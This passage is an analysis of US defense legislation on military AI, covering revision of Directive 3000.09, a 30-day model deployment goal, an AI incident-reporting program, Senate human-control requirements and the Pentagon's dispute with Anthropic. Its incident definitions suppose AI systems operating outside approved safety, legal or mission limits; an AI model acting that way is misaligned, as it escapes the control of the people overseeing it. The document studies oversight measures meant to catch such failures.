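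In its fiscal 2026 print, the House Armed Services Committee criticized the department's record on earlier AI laws, writing that Congress had ordered a range of AI efforts over several years but that adoption "has not matched the scale of the challenge". It told the CDAO to report by March 1, 2026, on the status of four of them, including an AI education strategy and a plan for managing software talent, both from the fiscal 2020 act. It was harsher about an order to retire outdated software, writing that the military departments "appear disinterested in the issue". The department has been slow to carry out statutes in this field, so the usual expectation that it will follow even nonbinding instructions looks too optimistic here.

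Members were still asking about the fiscal 2026 act six months after it became law. In June 2026, Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, offered a House Armed Services Committee amendment requesting a report on the department's plan to set up the defense AI institute described in section 224. Wittman wanted the Navy to explain how it was complying with section 1511, on the security of its telecommunications. Neither request proves that the department missed a deadline.

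Section 1511 largely overlaps with Bacon's proposal on mobile communications. His subcommittee had been working on the subject since the print he inherited, which called for an evaluation of products to protect the department's mobile devices. A year later, the committee wrote that it was "unsatisfied with responses to date" from the Navy about a pilot program in Guam to protect sailors' phones.

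## The fiscal 2027 bill and its rules for autonomous weapons

Of Bacon's three prints, only the last dealt with autonomous weapons. Three of its sections are about AI. Section 1513 would have the Secretary of Defense revise Directive 3000.09 and write policy for AI that helps plan attacks. Section 1512 would speed up the deployment of new AI models, and section 1501 would create a program for reporting AI failures. These section numbers come from the House Armed Services Committee draft of May 2026. Sections 1512 and 1513 of the fiscal 2026 act, which are already law, are different provisions that cover AI security.

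### The Iran war and the Anthropic dispute

The military used a lot of AI to plan strikes in the war with Iran, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Planners used to ask software for a "kill chain", the steps needed to hit a target they had already chosen. Clark said they now also ask it which targets to attack and what to attack them with. The many specialists on a conventional planning staff check one another's work, but it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its answer.

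Sara Jacobs had asked about such software at Bacon's hearing on May 14. The draft of section 1513 is stamped May 19 and has the highest log number of any cyber or AI section in the print, so the staff may have added it late. Her question may have prompted the section, but the timing does not prove it.

Congress was also reacting to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The military's use of AI in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, caused tension over the company's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Anthropic refused to permit "all lawful use" of its models because it did not think them reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, the conservative site Townhall reported. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain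 risk, which can exclude a supplier from defense work.

The courts have split over that decision. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2 to 1, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

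The lawsuits concern how the government may treat a supplier, so even a final ruling would not settle when a weapon may fire without human approval. Bacon did not mention the dispute in his markup speech or elsewhere in his release on the bill, *Bacon Lauds Progress on FY27 Defense Policy Bill*.

### Rewriting Directive 3000.09

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile, engages only targets that a person has selected. The requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies to both. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) pointed out that this phrase has never had a clear definition. Developers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an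 enemy who adapts.

Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, such as supervised systems that defend a base or ship against a sudden attack. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

Section 1513 would give the Secretary a year to revise the directive. He would also have to write policy for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including software that develops targets or matches weapons to them. Clark called this extension a "big change". It would almost certainly cover Maven. The Secretary could put the new rules in the directive or in a separate policy, but together the documents would have to include eight elements:

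1. Criteria for sorting systems into categories by mission, autonomy, human involvement and consequences.
2. Requirements for approving, validating, overseeing and using the systems in each category.
3. "Realistic and combat-effective" requirements for operator intervention, override mechanisms and resilience.
4. Requirements for auditability, traceability and accountability.
5. Procedures for rapidly fielding systems after material changes to their software, models, data or conditions of use.
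6. Risk controls and notifications for systems with conditional or temporary approval.
7. Testing and training in proportion to the risk and consequences.
8. Timelines for reviewing systems and uses that officials have already approved.

The first two elements matter most, because they would let the department set looser rules for software that schedules fuel deliveries than for software that recommends people to kill. But the Secretary would define the categories himself, and the bill sets no minimum level of human control for any of them. He could delete the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the directive and still comply with section 1513.

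The fifth element is ambiguous. The committee's summary refers to "rapid revalidation", which would mean quickly testing a system again after a change, but the bill text refers to rapidly fielding the system and does not mention a new test at that point. The seventh and eighth elements might still require one. The ambiguity could matter a great deal because AI developers change their models so often that the department would constantly have to decide whether a new test is required.

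If the president signed the bill on December 18, 2026, exactly a year after he signed the last one, the Secretary would have to send Congress an interim report by June 16, 2027, and complete the new policies by December 18, 2027. The Secretary would also have to brief the defense committees within 30 days of finishing the policies, which would mean by January 17, 2028, if he used the whole year. The department could continue all its current operations and programs in the meantime.

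After that, the department would report at least twice a year through 2032 on which systems and uses it had approved, restricted, suspended or sent for further review. Congress already requires a similar list for lethal autonomous weapons. Extending that requirement to planning software may be the most useful part of the section, because lawmakers could then ask about specific systems and uses.

### Thirty days from release to deployment

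Section 1512 would have the CDAO set up a framework for getting AI systems onto the department's shared platforms, such as GenAI.mil, within 30 days of the systems' public release. The software inside a particular drone would not count as a shared platform, because the definition excludes platforms for a single program or mission.

The framework would have to include standard steps for taking on a new vendor, security tests with simulated attacks, and a registry of each system's versions and performance. It would also let officials reuse earlier approvals, so they would not have to recheck a platform's access controls, for example, for every model that runs on it. Bacon had wanted faster purchasing and approval since he became chairman, and the framework would apply that goal to AI.

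The 30-day goal does not legally conflict with the department's testing duties. It is an objective with no penalty for missing it. The framework, however, must comply with every applicable testing requirement and be consistent with the AI security rules from the fiscal 2026 act. If a required test took 60 days, the department would have to miss the goal.

The goal could still lead the CDAO to prefer shorter tests, because his annual reports to Congress would mainly be about speed. He would have to measure how long evaluation, authorization, deployment and updates take, and report on progress toward 30 days every year through fiscal 2030. The section does not require him to count the flaws that testers find or the failures that occur after deployment. The administration has also proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control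 Association.

Early access would help, since the 30 days start at public release and the section does not stop a company from giving the department a model weeks before then. The department could also approve a model for office work first and for targeting later, but the policies that would separate those uses come from section 1513 and might not exist until the end of 2027. Section 1512 has no deadline for setting up the framework, so the department could start receiving models quickly before it has rules for using them in planning.

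### Reporting AI failures

Section 1501 would add a permanent program to title 10, the part of the US Code that governs the armed forces. The department would have to track two kinds of problem. An incident is an event in which an AI system does one of the following:

- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm;
- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits;
- materially degrades performance in real or realistic conditions;
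- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

The last of these covers near misses. A vulnerability is a weakness that could cause such trouble, even if it has not yet.

A designated official would decide whether each report needed a local, program-level or department-wide response. Suppose a planning tool lists a hospital as an enemy headquarters and an analyst notices before anyone orders a strike. The error is an incident even though nobody was hurt, because it could easily have led to serious harm. If a single headquarters using the tool had loaded an outdated map, a local response would probably be enough. If an update to the tool had introduced the error, every user would be exposed, and the official would coordinate a program-level response such as retesting or limits on use.

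If the fault was in a commercial model that many of the department's tools share, the response should be department-wide. Under the draft, only a department-wide response requires a written correction plan and proof that any fixes in it are in place before people continue using the system. But the draft gives no criteria for choosing a level, so the official's judgment could determine whether a flawed tool stays in use.

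Service members, civilian employees and contractors could report problems in good faith without punishment. Congress would receive yearly unclassified reports from 2027 through 2031, each with an optional classified annex.

### Requests about AI agents

The print's report language is more enthusiastic. Much of it concerns agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. The House Armed Services Committee asked for an evaluation of Project Thunderforge by March 1, 2027. The project uses AI agents to help commands with planning and simulation. The committee wants to know whether the agents make planning faster and better, whether they discover non-obvious strategies, and how the department will expand the project. It did not ask how often the agents make mistakes or who checks their plans.

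The CDAO is to brief the committee by March 31, 2027, on the department's wider strategy for AI agents. The briefing must cover security and include at least five examples of the agents' use in military operations. A separate report, due the same day, concerns AI that can work on its own without a network connection, which is relevant to Bacon's interest in jamming.

### The Senate committee's rules

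The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its bill on June 10. The Arms Control Association reported that its AI language largely follows a bill Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons had introduced two days earlier, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted the language into the base text. The language also draws on a bill from Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) credits Kelly with adding the provision on lethal force.

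The Senate text would put the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify some of what that requires. People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it off. The system would need fail-safes that return it to manual control, and it would have to keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. The text would also require the senior review by law and create a repository for AI failures and near misses, similar to the one in section 1501. That overlap gives the House program a better chance of surviving negotiations in some form.

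The only outright ban is on using these technologies for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban AI from nuclear targeting, and the bill's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic bills. Gizmodo reported that Senator Adam Schiff's bill would have given a human commander the final say over any action by an autonomous weapon. The Senate committee's text is more permissive. It largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and directs the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

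The Senate bill also deals with the lack of doctrine that Eugene Vindman raised at Bacon's hearing. It provides for a robotics and autonomous systems command that would develop doctrine and train forces. The Arms Control Association described the command as mandatory, but the Senate Armed Services Committee summary refers to "permitting" it.

### Department policy or law

The best argument for the House approach is that AI changes faster than Congress legislates. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in mission and target planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". But he expected that restrictions would be hard to loosen in time as the technology improved. His concern is a reason to prefer the House's text, since a directive is easier to change than a law, though he was not arguing against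 the Senate's.

The House draft also explicitly addresses the early stages of planning that worry Clark. An off switch on a missile does not help a commander who cannot tell why the software put a building on the target list.

The main weakness of the House approach is that it relies on the department to restrain itself. The department had just refused Anthropic's limits on how it could use Claude, and section 1513 would let it decide which limits to accept from Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that the House draft did nothing to strengthen requirements for human oversight and control. The complaint is accurate because the draft requires a policy on operator intervention but doesn't specify how much intervention is enough.

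In October, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged Congress to put robust guardrails in the final bill to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations. The case for putting limits in law is strongest for nuclear launch. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office argues that some decisions must stay with people however good AI becomes. Bender's worry about outdated restrictions has little force for nuclear launch, because no improvement in AI would be a reason to lift the ban.

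The House and Senate texts are compatible. Negotiators could take the Senate's minimum requirements for weapons and its nuclear ban, and use section 1513 to require the department to write more detailed rules for planning software. The result would be stronger than either bill alone. A statute also has support in the House, where Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, proposed one in July, according to Axios.

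### Bacon's part and the state of the bill

Bacon's markup speech was his first to cover autonomous weapons. He said the print would update the department's policies on them, "creating risk-informed requirements for approval, oversight, testing, human involvement", and eventual use. He also praised the framework for rapid AI adoption. He did not mention the incident program or the extension to planning software, the larger change in section 1513.

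Rep. Don Bacon's office counted 33 of his provisions and amendments in the committee's bill and named 32 of them. Only one of the 32 is mainly about AI. It would keep adversary countries' AI companies out of the department's systems. Another calls for a report on cloud computing, including moving AI work between providers. Others concern nuclear command aircraft, defense of the Baltic states and a panel on athletics at the service academies.

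The list includes the print's section on quantum computing, so Bacon was willing to claim parts of the print as his own. He did not claim any of the three AI sections. He accepted them as chairman and promoted two, but there is no good evidence that he proposed them.

The committee approved the bill by 44 to 12 on the night of June 4 to 5, whereas the votes on Bacon's two earlier bills had been nearly unanimous. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) described charged debates over the Iran war. The war mattered even more on the floor, where the House passed the bill by only 216 to 212 on July 22. According to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026), most Democrats opposed it because they saw a vote for it as support for the war. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version for the same reason the week before.

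House Republicans also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification rules. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him that act, and Senate Republican leaders said they lacked the votes to pass it. These obstacles could stop the AI provisions, though they have little to do with AI.

In mid-October the latest texts were still the House-passed bill and the Senate committee's draft, which Cooper and Burke (2026) compared in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. Brest (2026) wrote in *The GOP's national security lame-duck priorities* that, as of November 16, Republicans had only weeks left to pass their agenda before losing power. Negotiators appear not to have released an agreed text by December 5. The final versions of the two previous defense bills came out in December,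 so an agreement was still possible, but negotiators had less than a month before the current Congress ended.
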